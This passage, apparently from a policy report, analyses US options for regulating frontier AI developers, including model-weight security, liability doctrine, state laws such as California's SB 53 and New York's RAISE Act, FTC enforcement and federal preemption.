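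Biosafety levels are a better precedent than the nuclear categories. Experts assign biosafety levels by judging how easily a germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists, and laboratories have worked with those judgements for decades. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities mainly by how much of each radioactive substance they hold, which staff can measure. Models have no comparable quantity, and test results depend on the tester's skill, as they did in CAISI's hijacking tests. RAND's five security levels would give the agencies a starting point for the safeguards.

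Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check how well a model is protected against theft while it is still in training. The idea comes from bank supervision and nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. Bank supervision shows that access is not enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. The AI framework would give examiners access but does not specify what they could order a company to do.

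The proposal's penalties are clearer for military and intelligence work. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented their systems could be liable for the harm. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military supplier can avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. A supplier that conceals a known danger already loses this protection. The proposal would change the law more for a company that should have found a danger but did not look.

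### State laws that refer to national standards

Several states already give national standards some legal effect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and how they protect unreleased model weights. A developer can choose which standards to use, but it must follow the framework it publishes, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer that promised in its framework to adopt a NIST overlay would therefore be legally bound to follow guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

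SB 53 has a second, more direct link to federal policy. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated document instead, and it violates state law if it doesn't. Under the state's rules, developers generally have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The October guidance on AI incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA might qualify if the agencies added firm deadlines. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, expects California's choices to affect policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

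New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors group an Illinois statute, SB 315, with these frontier-safety laws.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework) or a similar framework. However, the law mainly forbids a few deliberate abuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, so the defence gives developers little reason to protect their model weights.

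Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI gave companies a defence if they followed NIST's AI framework and found and corrected a violation. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it with a narrower law in 2026, before the original had taken effect.

An older and more durable example is an Ohio law that, since 2018, has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to SP 800-53, SP 800-171 or another listed framework. When NIST revises its document, a company has a year to conform to the new version. The defence covers breaches of personal and similar information, so a legislature that wanted to protect model weights would have to add them.

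### Guidance as a measure of reasonable care

Even without a statute, a court may ask whether a company took reasonable care. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company owed a duty, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. NIST guidance can be evidence of what was reasonable, but it is not conclusive.

American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

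B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that two-person approval for access to weights costs $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 3% to 1%. If a theft would do $500 million of harm to other people, the precaution prevents an expected $10 million of harm a year, so a company that omits it looks careless.

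A developer also cannot defend itself merely by showing that its rivals are no better. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Causation would be harder to prove. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to trace the attack to that model, and the developer would argue that it is not responsible for what criminals do. A detailed NIST overlay would help the hospital only by showing which precautions the developer knew about and skipped.

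The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Two court decisions show how it can use guidance. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it pursue a case against the hotel company Wyndham, which hackers had broken into three times. The judges noted that a security guidebook the FTC published in 2007 had helped give the company fair notice. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded a "reasonable" security programme without naming specific steps. The FTC can therefore use general guidance to argue that a company fell short, but its orders to improve need precise requirements. An overlay with measurable controls could supply them.

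The FTC's authority over how developers secure model weights is uncertain. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show substantial injury to consumers, and a thief who copies a model may not harm the developer's customers. The FTC can more easily challenge a false security claim. Its staff have also cautioned that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is not a checklist and that there is no such thing as complying with it, which limits how far a company can rely on the framework in its defence.

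### The case for duties and the case against

The House Science Committee's bill reflects the view that developers cooperate with NIST because it cannot punish them. CAISI's staff found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI gave them access, and a company that feared a fine might have responded through its lawyers instead. Voluntary documents are also easier to update than contract rules, which still require defence contractors to follow the 2020 revision of SP 800-171.

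Aviation shows that a regulator can enforce binding rules and still encourage people to report mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report theirs to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration enforces thousands of binding rules, but it generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Congress could likewise protect AI developers that report flaws early and still penalise those that leave their model weights unguarded. It could use the Ohio law as a model for keeping these duties current.

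Supporters of binding rules argue that a company with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Some AI developers now agree. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, and the services that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. Both companies would have to comply with such rules, but large companies can also afford compliance more easily than smaller competitors.

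The leading American developers agreed to the White House's testing framework in August, and several signed the safety accord in September. Sceptics of binding law have their best argument in the fact that these developers have not opted out. But agreeing is easy until a test threatens to delay a release, and a company can withdraw when that happens.

Neither House bill would make NIST an enforcer, which weakens another objection, that enforcement would lose NIST the trust of the companies and foreign delegates who help it write standards. The FRONTIER Act puts the new Under Secretary in charge of rules and licences. NIST has long written compulsory standards for federal agencies while other offices oversee compliance, and it has kept its reputation as a technical body. But NIST and the Under Secretary would both answer to the Commerce Secretary, so developers may want the law to keep NIST's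 test records from the official who could fine them.

The office might also be too weak to do its job. It would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days, license verifiers and read incident reports from companies that can outbid it for staff. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its head without a Senate vote, which would make the post quicker to fill and its holder easier to control. Obernolte's doubts about CAISI's $20 million apply even more strongly to an office with regulatory powers. Congress could reduce the strain by phasing in the duties. Companies could start reporting incidents and publishing frameworks at once, since neither requires licensed verifiers, and verification could begin when there are enough of them.

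### Should federal law displace state law?

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal AI law must override state laws. Londono says a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating, as the country has learned from other digital technologies. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors share the concern. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and 50 different state audits of the same servers would take engineers away from securing them.

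Safety and consumer groups prefer a federal minimum that states could exceed. They can point out that the patchwork of state laws is still small, because New York copied much of California's law and a developer can meet both with largely the same framework. Both states also passed their laws while Congress was still debating. California can already fine a developer for breaking its own published plan to protect model weights, and no federal agency has a specific power to do so.

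The FRONTIER Act partly accommodates this view. The earlier Great American AI Act draft would have displaced state rules on AI development generally, while the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, including negligence, and their rules on how people use AI. But those three subjects are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois statute, and the bill's summary does not include the earlier draft's three-year limit.

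Whether the exchange is a good one could depend on timing. If the federal bar took effect when the president signed the bill, states would lose their rules at least 180 days before the Under Secretary had to finish the minimum requirements for frameworks. NIST has missed two of its own targets for the AI overlays, so the gap could well be longer. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal rule takes effect. Developers would have to follow state law until then, but they would still get Londono's single national standard as soon as the Commerce Department had written it.
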